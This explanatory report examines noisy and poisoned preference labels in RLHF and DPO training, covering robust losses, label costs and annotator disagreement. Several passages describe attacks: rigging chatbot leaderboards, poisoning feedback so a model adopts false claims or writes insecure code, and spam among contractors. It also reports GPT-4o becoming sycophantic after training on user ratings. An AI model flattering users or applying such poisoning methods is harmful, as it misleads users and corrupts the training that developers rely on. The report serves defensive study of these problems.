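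Human labels also made the AI labels better. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, AI models agreed with the human-verified label 75% of the time when working alone, and 93% of the time when given human guidance and similar human-labelled examples. On subjective pairs, agreement rose from 63% to 84%. If every disagreement were a random error, the break-even formula would make the guided labels worth three times as much as the unguided ones on objective pairs and seven times as much on subjective pairs. These estimates are probably too high, because the human-verified labels came from the same procedure as the guided ones.

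Liu and colleagues conclude that the human-verified pairs, a couple of percent of the final data, account for most of the improvement, though their scaling curves show the largest gains in the automatic second stage. The two findings are compatible because the second stage relies on a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, so a modest number of expensive labels determined how much the developers could gain from millions of cheap ones. When the filter combined this reward model with the best model from the first stage, people agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. For a filter built from two older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%.

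They also give a sample budget of $50,000, with human labels at $0.50 per pair, guided AI labels at $0.05 and automatic curation at $0.01. One suggested split is 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million automatically curated pairs, but the first two items alone use up the $50,000. Cutting the guided labels to 200,000 would leave $15,000 for 1.5 million curated pairs. This revised split, which is a plan rather than an experiment, would spend half of the money on human labels for about 3% of the pairs.

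### Sending selected pairs to people

When human labels are scarce, it matters which pairs get them. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, had one AI model label a whole dataset and a second model estimate the probability that each label was wrong. People then reviewed the most suspicious cases. This saved up to 90% of the human work, and models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained on fully human labels on most datasets. Other models were usually better than GPT-4o at finding GPT-4o's errors.

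The tasks were to classify images and short texts and to answer questions about pictures, where the researchers could treat the human label as the truth. Preference pairs are harder, and the second model may share the first one's biases.

At the prices above, human review of every tenth preference pair would add an average of $0.13 per pair in the dataset to the one-cent cost of an AI label. The total is about 89% less than the cost of having people label everything, but by the break-even formula the review is still not worth paying for. Suppose 20% of the AI labels are wrong at random, and reviewers happen to check only wrong labels and correct them all, cutting the error rate to 10%. The value of a pair rises from 36% to 64% of a clean one, but the same 14 cents would have bought 14 unreviewed pairs, together worth about five clean ones. Human review is therefore worth paying for only to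 correct errors that more labels will not average out, and the developer should use it where such errors are likely.

A pair is worth more of an annotator's time if people find it clear and the model gets it wrong, so the best pairs to send people are not quite the same as the hardest ones. When two answers are nearly tied, a human label is close to random, and the model learns little from it however much it costs. Liu and colleagues had their annotators start with pairs that had a fairly objective answer and little controversy, and discard any they couldn't decide.

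### How much of the saving comes from the robust loss

Banerjee et al. and Liu et al. both trained with ordinary loss functions. The savings they report come from cheaper labels and better selection, so a developer could get them without the error-tolerant methods.

The papers that propose robust losses don't appear to show that these losses reach the same quality as ordinary training for less money, which a claim of savings would require. Chowdhury and colleagues don't price the extra labels their method needs, and the main text of *When Human Preferences Flip* gives no dollar figures.

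Results from Luo and colleagues give a rough estimate of the saving. With 30% of labels flipped at random, robust DPO had a win rate of 40%. Ordinary DPO had about 42% at 20% flips and 34.5% at 30%, so it would have needed a flip rate of roughly 22% to match. If a perfect label costs $1.30, the break-even prices at flip rates of 22% and 30% are $0.41 and $0.21. The robust loss would then save about $0.20 a label, or $4,000 for the roughly 20,000 pairs in the test, minus the cost of estimating the flip rate. That would be worthwhile for human labels. At a cent each, AI labels for the whole dataset would cost only about $200, which is less than the $520 needed for experts to check 400 pairs to estimate the flip rate.

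## What tolerance costs when labels are right or people disagree

The estimate that robust DPO saves $0.20 a label assumes that 30% of the labels are wrong. If far fewer are wrong, or if the surprising labels are sincere opinions, robust DPO can make the model worse.

### Results with no added flips

Xu and colleagues also trained Pythia-1B on their two datasets without flipping any labels (all figures are percentages):

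| Method | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 87.0 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 99.2 | 88.4 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Robust DPO | 96.8 | 77.3 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| ROPO | 98.8 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 88.7 | 73.1 | 66.9 |

On HH_Golden, robust DPO's win rate was about 10 points below ordinary DPO's, and ROPO's was more than 16 points below. Conservative DPO and FA-DPO did no worse than ordinary DPO. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts, so the choice of prompts would usually shift the difference between two methods by only a point or two. A shift that small can't explain the gaps on HH_Golden, but it could easily explain the 1.4 points that separate the five methods on UltraFeedback.

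The results probably differ between the datasets because HH_Golden has almost no wrong labels. GPT-4 wrote its preferred answers, and every method learned to rank nearly all the pairs correctly. Robust DPO keeps making sizeable updates on such pairs long after the model has learned them. If ε is 0.1 and the model already gives the labelled winner a 99% chance of being preferred, the gradient weight is 0.135, compared with 0.01 for DPO. ROPO discards uncertain pairs or gives them less weight, but in clean data these are mostly hard pairs with correct labels. UltraFeedback has more doubtful labels, including many on pairs whose scores were nearly tied. Robust DPO, ROPO and FA-DPO all ranked its test pairs better than DPO did, though this didn't improve the answers they generated.

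The win rates are limited evidence because they come from a single model with a billion parameters and appear to reflect one training run per setting. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in HH_Golden, robust DPO's win rate rose from 77.3% to 82.8% and ROPO's from 70.5% to 81.2%. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped that much, so some of the apparent loss in win rate on clean data may be variation between runs. The paper also doesn't list the ε used for robust DPO. At ε = 0 robust DPO is identical to DPO, so the 10-point gap between them came either from a nonzero ε or from chance.

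For the larger Llama and Mistral models, Xu and colleagues report results only with 20% and 40% of labels flipped. The closest evidence on a larger model is from Chowdhury and colleagues, whose robust DPO beat DPO with Llama-2-7B on the original HH-RLHF labels. Those labels contain many errors, so that test doesn't measure how much tolerating label errors hurts performance when the labels are correct either.

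Even if robust DPO's 10-point loss is real, it might be worth accepting for protection against flipped labels. With 10% of HH_Golden flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate fell to 34%, 49 points below robust DPO's. On these figures, robust DPO is the better choice of the two if the developer thinks the chance of such flips is more than about one in six. But FA-DPO did better than robust DPO both with and without the flips, so a developer who trusts the experiment has no reason to accept that loss.

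Xu and colleagues report that FA-DPO takes about as much computation as DPO, or less, because it goes through the data once and gets its features from calculations already done in training.

### A wrong guess at the flip rate

Robust DPO recovers the readers' true preferences only if the developer enters the right flip rate. Suppose a share $p$ of careful readers prefer the fuller beach summary, the true flip rate is $\varepsilon$, and the developer enters $\varepsilon_a$. With many labels, the model learns a preference $q$ given by

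$$q - \tfrac12 = \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon_a}\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If the developer assumes 30% flips and the true rate is 10%, the fraction is 0.8/0.4, so the model learns twice the majority's real lead. In the reverse case it learns half:

| Readers who prefer the fuller summary | Learned with 30% assumed, 10% true | Learned with 10% assumed, 30% true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 55% |
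| 70% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | no limit | 70% |
| 100% | no limit | 75% |

"No limit" means the formula gives a preference above 100%. No model can reach that, so training keeps widening the margin for as long as it runs. When the assumed rate is 30% and the true rate is 10%, this happens on every pair where more than 75% of readers agree.

A small $\beta$ magnifies the difference between 70% and 90%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chowdhury and colleagues used, a learned preference of 70% means that the model's odds of favoring the fuller summary are about 4,800 times the reference model's. At 90%, they are 3.5 billion times the reference model's.

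With robust DPO, overestimating the label error rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. If a developer assumes 10% when the true rate is 30%, robust DPO learns a preference of 60%, which is still closer to the readers' preferences than the 58% ordinary DPO would learn. But if the true rate is 10%, any guess above about 17% gives a worse estimate than no correction at all. Conservative DPO makes the model underconfident instead of overconfident. If the developer assumes 30% when the true rate is 10%, it learns a preference of only 56%.

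Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor check on the guessed rate. In theory, none of these settings changes which answer the model ranks higher, so all of them would score the same. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test a deliberately wrong rate, and a real model trained on each pair only once or twice may not reach the limit the formula gives.

### A wrong guess at the attack budget

Trim-K's guarantee does not hold if the developer sets the attack budget $K$ too low, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* measures the harm from setting it too high. With $K$ set to 48,000 for 160,000 unattacked pairs, the divergence from a model trained on all of them was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Flipping 48,000 labels at random and using no defence gave a divergence of 0.041, so using Trim-K when there was no attack did a little under half as much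 harm as leaving the random errors untreated.

The pairs Trim-K drops are also more useful than most, because pairs with very different answers seem to carry more information. When the researchers instead removed the same number of pairs at random from clean data, the divergence was about 0.009 lower than with Trim-K, with regularization in both cases.

Regularization does more harm than trimming. On clean data, regularization alone produced a divergence of 0.069, more than undefended DPO showed when 30% of labels were flipped at random.

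In the tests with 6,000 pairs per dataset, regularized Trim-K was not worth using when the attack corrupted 5% of the labels. At 10%, it did about as much harm as the attack on Stanford Human Preferences, and using it was still worse than having no defence on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. At 20%, it helped on all three datasets. An attacker who flips 150 labels on one medicine corrupts a far smaller share of the labels than any of these.

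Setting $K$ to a correct upper bound on the share of flipped labels did not reliably help either. With 20% of labels flipped in HH-RLHF, divergence under plain Trim-K rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 with $K$ at 32%, although the guarantee applies only at the 32% setting. With regularization, divergence stayed between 0.063 and 0.064 whatever $K$ was.

### Sincere minorities

Now suppose that 85% of annotators always prefer the fuller of two accurate summaries, 15% always prefer the shorter one, and nobody makes a mistake. The labels are all correct in the sense that they report what each person wants. With many labels and enough training, the methods would learn the following preferences for the fuller summary:

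| Method | Learned preference |
|---|---|
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.15 | about 75% |
| DPO | 85% |
| R³M, λ = 0.3 | 95% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.15 | 100% |
| FA-DPO, ε = 0.15 for every pair | 100% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 100% |

Under FA-DPO, the model can lose the minority's preference because the minority's labels get too little weight to offset the majority's. At the start, the model gives each summary a probability of 50% and every label has the same weight, so the majority pushes the model towards the fuller summary. Ordinary DPO stops when that summary reaches 85%, because 85 majority labels with a weight of 0.15 balance 15 minority labels with a weight of 0.85. At that point, FA-DPO gives majority labels a weight of 0.12 and minority labels only 0.35, so the majority still pushes about twice as hard and the model moves further. At 95%, a minority label has a weight of only 0.18 under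 FA-DPO, compared with 0.95 under DPO, and the majority still pushes harder.

Hölder-DPO favors the larger group most. At its default setting, a label has the same weight whether the model assigns it a probability of 85% or 15%, so the model keeps moving toward the larger group's preference throughout training, even if that group supplied only 51% of the labels. The weights shrink as the model approaches certainty, so a real training run may stop before the model gets there.

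A better estimate of ε cannot fix this using the labels alone, because a unanimous preference with 15% random flips would give the same proportions as 15% real dissent. A developer needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

But ordinary DPO already serves the minority poorly, and the robust methods make the problem worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, a learned preference of 85% for the fuller summary multiplies its odds under the reference model by about 34 million. Unless the reference model strongly favoured short summaries, users will hardly ever see one.

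### Why annotators disagree

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much real disagreement is sincere. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several human labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

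Three of the researchers then read 50 divergent pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
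| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and two attentive people could disagree about which was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that over 75% are influenced by things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

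This is good evidence that dissent is often reasonable, but weaker evidence of how often annotators dissent by mistake. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators to explain or repeat their choices. They would have counted someone who clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair as having a view about length. With 50 pairs per dataset, each percentage could be off by more than ten points, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes.

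Still, the usual ways of handling such pairs are hard to defend. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them. Other developers take a majority vote and train on the result. A reward model trained this way on HelpSteer2's five-point scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. On MultiPref, a strong public model from Skywork gave one answer an average 76% probability of being preferred on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

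Win rates are unlikely to reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges also pick a clear winner when people are divided, and that they give lower scores to models that ask what an unclear prompt means or refuse an unsafe one. A robust loss that removes a minority's preferences could therefore raise the win rate, as long as the judge agrees with the majority.

### Training for several groups

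Zhang and colleagues modeled disagreement by training reward models on every annotator's label to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide spread means that people are likely to differ. Given one pair of answers that annotators disagreed on and one that they agreed on, both chosen at random, these models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to tell which was which. A robust method could use such predictions to recognize that a surprising label on a pair people disagree about is probably a matter of opinion.

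Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, go further and train for the group that would otherwise do worst. They prove that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method uses expectation-maximization to sort preferences into $K$ groups (here $K$ is the number of groups, not an attack budget) and learns a reward model $r_k$ for each. It then trains the language model on

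$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In the summary example, suppose each person gets a reward of 1 for the kind of summary they prefer and 0 for the other. A model that maximises the average reward always writes the fuller summary, which 85% of people prefer. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min model writes each kind half the time, so everyone is satisfied half the time. The average reward falls from 0.85 to 0.5, which is a large loss if the developer can ask users how long a summary they want.

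The method also can't detect why a group agrees. If 15% of the labels came from people working together to promote one brand of laptop, they too would look like a group with consistent preferences, and the max-min objective would protect their preferences as much as any other group's.

*MPO* (2025) points out that training several reward models and then using reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable. It proposes combining preferences in a post-processing step that needs less computation.

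### What it costs to tell dissent from error

In principle, robust training methods can distinguish errors from disagreement without guessing, by using information about who gave each label or collecting a second one, but whether this works depends on how they use that information. RE-PO, for instance, tracks which annotator gave each label but still treats dissent as error, because Cao and colleagues estimate an annotator's reliability from how well their labels fit the model's predictions.

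Suppose an annotator labels only summaries and always prefers the shorter one. If RE-PO initially estimates their reliability at 80%, and the model gives the fuller summary an 85% chance of being better, the estimate drops to 41% after one update, 11% after two and 2% after three. Below 50%, a label counts in the loss as evidence for the opposite answer, so the annotator's labels effectively become votes for the fuller summary.

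Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers the true reliabilities if the model is perfectly calibrated, but they assume that each pair has one correct label for everybody. One of their tests used MultiPref, where Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to taste. RE-PO raised the win rate there by five points, but nobody knows how much of that gain came from correcting mistakes rather than siding with the majority.

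A better use of identity is to compare each annotator's answers when they label the same pair twice. Someone with a steady minority view gives the same answer again, while someone who slips 10% of the time contradicts themselves on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of repeated pairs. Having annotators relabel 400 of their own pairs would estimate a 10% flip rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. At $1.30 a label, that costs $520, the same as having experts check 400 pairs, but it doesn't count a difference of opinion as an error. It misses mistakes that people make every time, such as preferring answers with dead links. It also counts people who have no real preference as careless, and Ghafouri and colleagues found quite a few such people.

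This gives an error rate for the whole dataset, but finding out which pairs divide people takes several annotators per pair. Four labels on each of 10,000 pairs cost $52,000, compared with $13,000 for one. Four randomly chosen annotators would still include nobody from a 15% minority on about half of the pairs. To have a 90% chance of including at least one such person, a developer would need 15 labels on each pair, which would cost $19.50 per pair.

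Recording who labelled what is much cheaper, provided each person labels enough pairs. An annotator who chooses the shorter summary in 18 of 20 pairs clearly has a preference, and the developer can model it separately without buying more labels. But this works only if the developer hires identifiable people and keeps the records. With a single AI judge, the cheapest source of labels, there are no annotators to compare, however many times it votes.

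## Whether cheaper collection makes attacks easier

A company with a popular chatbot can get preference labels for almost nothing. It can show some users two answers to their question and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. Users often know more about their own question than a hired annotator would. But the company may know little about who these users are, and anyone who wants to influence the model can sign up and rate answers.

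A developer who uses cheaper labels because the training method tolerates errors may therefore get both more careless mistakes and more sabotage.

### One allowance for both kinds of error

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels. Annotators got 20% of them wrong by honest mistake, and saboteurs falsified another 1%. Trim-K's guarantee holds only if $K$, the number of pairs it discards, is at least the number of wrong labels, so the developer has to set $K$ to 21,000, about a fifth of the data. If honest mistakes made up 5% instead of 20%, a $K$ of 6,000 would be enough.

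The guarantee also gets weaker as $K$ grows. If every pair has the same score $s$, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* bounds the gradient error by $0.18s$ for 6,000 wrong labels and $0.69s$ for 21,000. When training starts, the average gradient can't be longer than $0.5s$, so the larger bound allows an error large enough to start training in the opposite direction.

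If the honest mistakes are unrelated to the scores, most of the labels discarded under this allowance are correct (about 16,600 of 21,000), and about 16,600 wrong labels stay in the data.

The developer could instead set $K$ to 1,000, which covers only the sabotaged labels. The guarantee would then compare the result with a model trained on the honest labels, including the mistaken ones, and the limit would fall to $0.03s$. This is probably the better choice, since random mistakes weaken preferences but rarely reverse them. But the number of sabotaged labels is hard to estimate. An expert check of 400 labels is far too imprecise, and it counts mistakes and sabotage together.

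Attackers also need fewer false labels when annotators are careless. Suppose an attacker adds falsely labeled pairs similar to the earlier 200 about one medicine. If the honest annotators make no mistakes, the attacker needs 200 false labels to cancel their majority. At a 5% error rate the attacker needs 180, and at 20%, 120. Going from 5% to 20% reduces the number by a third, but this may matter less than how easily the attacker can get 120 labels into the dataset.

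### What false labels cost an attacker

Researchers have studied that question most closely on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who enter a prompt and choose between two anonymous answers. The votes can also affect training. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) note in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that open platforms like this one have helped researchers train reward models.

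Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, write the cost of manipulating such a ranking as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attack takes, $m$ is the number one account can take, and $c_{\text{account}}$ and $c_{\text{action}}$ are the prices of an account and an action. The last term is the one-time cost of learning to recognise which model wrote an answer, about $440 in their setup.

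In a simulation based on past votes, moving one model from second place to first took 696 votes. The attacker had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because the model appeared in only a few of the comparisons. The table applies the formula to this case. The price and limit in the second row are assumptions for illustration:

| Rules of the platform | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| No defences | about $440 |
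| 50 prompts per account, accounts cost $1 each | about $1,340 |
| Every prompt must be new | about $99,000 |

The last rule is so expensive for the attacker because they have to learn to recognise the model's answer to each new prompt, which costs about $2.20 per prompt. The rule does little against a company that promotes its own model and can mark the model's answers in a way only the company can detect.

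Other attacks need fewer prompts. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) improved a model's rank with hundreds of votes by also voting in comparisons that did not involve it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of about 100,000 votes and found that adding less than 2% more votes could move many models up two or three places. Adding 10% moved some up by as many as 20.

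All of these are simulations, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. The site had bot detection and other defences, but Zhao and colleagues had got 100 automated votes past the live site's checks in October 2024. They voted for a tie every time to avoid distorting the results.

Someone poisoning training data can avoid the largest costs in the formula because they don't need to know which model wrote an answer and can use every comparison they see. On a channel with no login and no limits, submitting 120 false labels about a medicine might take an afternoon.

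With vetted annotators, the same attack is much harder if the developer assigns pairs at random. Suppose 100 annotators label 1,000 pairs each, and 200 of the 100,000 pairs concern the medicine. A single saboteur will see about two of them. If the honest annotators are wrong 20% of the time, saboteurs have to make up 37.5% of the workforce before half the labels on the medicine are wrong (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5).

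Much of this protection comes from the random assignment. Vetted annotators who choose their own topics, like the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, could each write dozens of prompts about the medicine. An attacker who chooses the prompts may not need any false labels. In one simulated attack, Fleisig and colleagues added copies of real votes, all in a language that the promoted model handled well. As few as 500 copies could change a ranking, and 10,000 moved some models up 15 places. As with the laptop pairs, there are no wrong labels for a robust loss to correct.

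### Contractors nobody checked

Paying annotators doesn't guarantee that anyone has vetted them. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine into Scale AI, which supplies training data. According to internal documents and former contractors, between March 2023 and April 2024 spammers overran a programme meant to employ experts for Google. They submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT. Many got paid, and some whom the company caught came back using a VPN to hide their location. A former manager said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked that workers had them.

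Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. It is unknown how much of the spam, if any, Google trained on.

These contractors apparently wanted money and had no interest in changing the model. But a saboteur could have got in the same way and been paid for the work, which would make the price of an action negative in the cost formula above.

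### Ratings from ordinary users

Users' ratings can distort a model's training even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its assessment an early one, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

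None of the methods in the earlier sections would obviously have helped. A user who gives flattery a thumbs-up usually means to. The label is wrong only by the standard of the developer's published guidelines for the model, which discourage flattery. As with the crowdworkers' dead links, more ratings from the same people wouldn't help.

OpenAI's checks before release partly relied on the same kind of evidence. The company tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

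A hostile user can have a more specific aim, such as teaching the model a false claim. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, including 200 from the attacker. For most tests they used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from ratings of single answers. In multiple-choice questions about an imaginary animal, training raised the rate at which the model chose the attacker's false claim from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

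The results for open-ended answers were mixed. After the attack, 60% of the model's coding solutions were insecure. But when the researchers asked open-ended questions about the imaginary animal or the news, the model mostly went back to what it had known before. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. The researchers describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but they report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. They also had no access to any filters that commercial companies apply.

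The most important finding for cheap data is that, in the multiple-choice tests on financial news, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings and much less on their share. Adding more honest ratings may therefore give a developer little protection. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite for leaderboards, where the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

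The two results are consistent. Every honest vote helps determine a model's overall rank, but, as in the medicine example, feedback on other subjects does not correct a false claim about the stock market.

### Making cheap labels harder to abuse

Some remedies reduce honest mistakes and sabotage together. Annotation companies often mix in questions with known answers to catch careless workers, but a chatbot company can't easily do that when users write the prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get round this by having two different models write the two answers. If experts prefer model A's answers 74% of the time, an attentive user should too, while a user who clicks at random will choose A only half the time. They write the probability that user $j$ picks A as

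$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the share of comparisons that A deserves to win and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from zero to one. This is the earlier formula for uniform flips with $\eta_j = 1-2\varepsilon$, so an attentiveness of 0.6 corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. A few tens of expert labels are enough to estimate $\mu$. Expectation-maximization then estimates how attentiveness varies among users, and the developer drops the least attentive ones.

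Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. They kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. The filter raised the win rate by one to six points, depending on the dataset and the mix of users. It had no effect when the same model wrote both answers, because attentive and careless users choose A equally often in that case. A very large gap between the models makes attentive and careless users easy to tell apart, but the trained model may learn less from the pairs.

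The filter would also remove a saboteur who always picks the worse answer, because that person would get an attentiveness near zero, like a careless user. A saboteur who falsifies only selected labels would pass, as under RE-PO. With $\mu$ at 0.74, a user who falsifies five of 50 labels will choose A about 35 times instead of 37, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Thirty such accounts could supply 150 false labels.

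Huang and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to detect attackers by comparing each voter's votes with the usual pattern. The test caught attackers who voted at random when the model they were promoting was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers too, but made the leaderboard less accurate.

Agreement between annotators is an even weaker guide on matters of taste. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to compare essays on open questions, and the students agreed very little despite clear criteria and unlimited time. The researchers point out that saboteurs can go unnoticed on such questions. They also compared careless votes with hostile ones. When 10% of votes were random, two of three models moved five places, one up and one down, whereas all three moved up at least four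 places when 10% were hostile.

Limiting how much each person can contribute doesn't require the developer to guess anyone's motives. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on what honest users normally do, for instance the median number of votes. For narrow attacks, a limit per topic would work better than a limit on the total. If each account can contribute five labels on any one medicine, an attacker needs 24 accounts to submit 120 false labels about it, and few honest users would reach the limit. The limit offers little protection if accounts are easy to get, which is why both leaderboard teams recommend some form of verified login. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

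A small trusted set is more useful when the cheap labels are fairly clean. Suppose an attacker has made exactly half of the labels on the medicine wrong, and experts run the earlier check of ten pairs on each of 500 subjects:

| Honest mistakes | Wrong labels that trigger a closer look | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 of 10 | 95% | about 6 |
| 20% | 5 of 10 | 62% | about 16 |

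The expert labels cost the same in both rows. So a developer who saves money by accepting more careless labels ends up with a weaker check against sabotage or has to spend part of the savings on expert labels.

All of these remedies are easier with a record of where each label came from. Once the experts have found a suspicious subject, the developer can check whether the wrong labels came from many people or from a few new accounts, and can remove everything those accounts submitted. The developer can also treat labels from different sources separately. If 80,000 labels come from vetted annotators and 20,000 from anonymous users, the developer can limit how much the anonymous labels count on any subject, and can compare the two groups to find biases like the taste for flattery.

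### Annotators with a reason to misreport

Some annotators exaggerate their preferences to make the model suit them, without being careless or malicious. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask what it would take to remove the incentive to exaggerate. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

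Their simplest example has two annotators, here called Ann and Ben, and two possible answers. The first answer is worth 0.5 to each of them. The second is worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben. A method that maximises the average reward picks the first answer, which averages 0.5 against 0.375 for the second. But if Ann pretends to dislike the quality that Ben values, the first answer appears to be worth nothing to her, and the method picks the second. Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

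The max-min method that protects the worst-off group isn't strategyproof either. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make one method that maximises the average produce an almost arbitrarily bad result.

Complete protection can mean losing most of the achievable reward. With $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward, however many labels it has, so with 100 annotators the guarantee is at most 1%. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter can ignore what everyone else wants, and choosing between two fixed options can exclude every good answer. This is the worst case, and annotators who mostly agree would lose far less.

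So the researchers settle for making lies nearly useless. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each annotator, takes the median of these estimates feature by feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under a cautious reading of the result. An exaggeration that would shift an average a long way hardly moves a median. Under some further assumptions, including rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, an annotator with $n$ labels can gain at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying. If everyone is truthful, the shortfall from the best average reward is at most of the order

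$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where both limits leave out constants and a factor for how well each annotator's pairs cover the possible behaviours.

Adding annotators shrinks the first term, which suits cheap feedback from a crowd, but increases the second unless each annotator also supplies many more labels. With 100 annotators and ten features, the second term falls below one only when each annotator has labelled over 100,000 pairs. These are upper limits, and a real system might need far fewer labels, but the method is poorly suited to users who each rate a handful of answers. The method also requires a record of which labels came from the same person, because anyone who can open enough accounts to outnumber the honest annotators can control the median.
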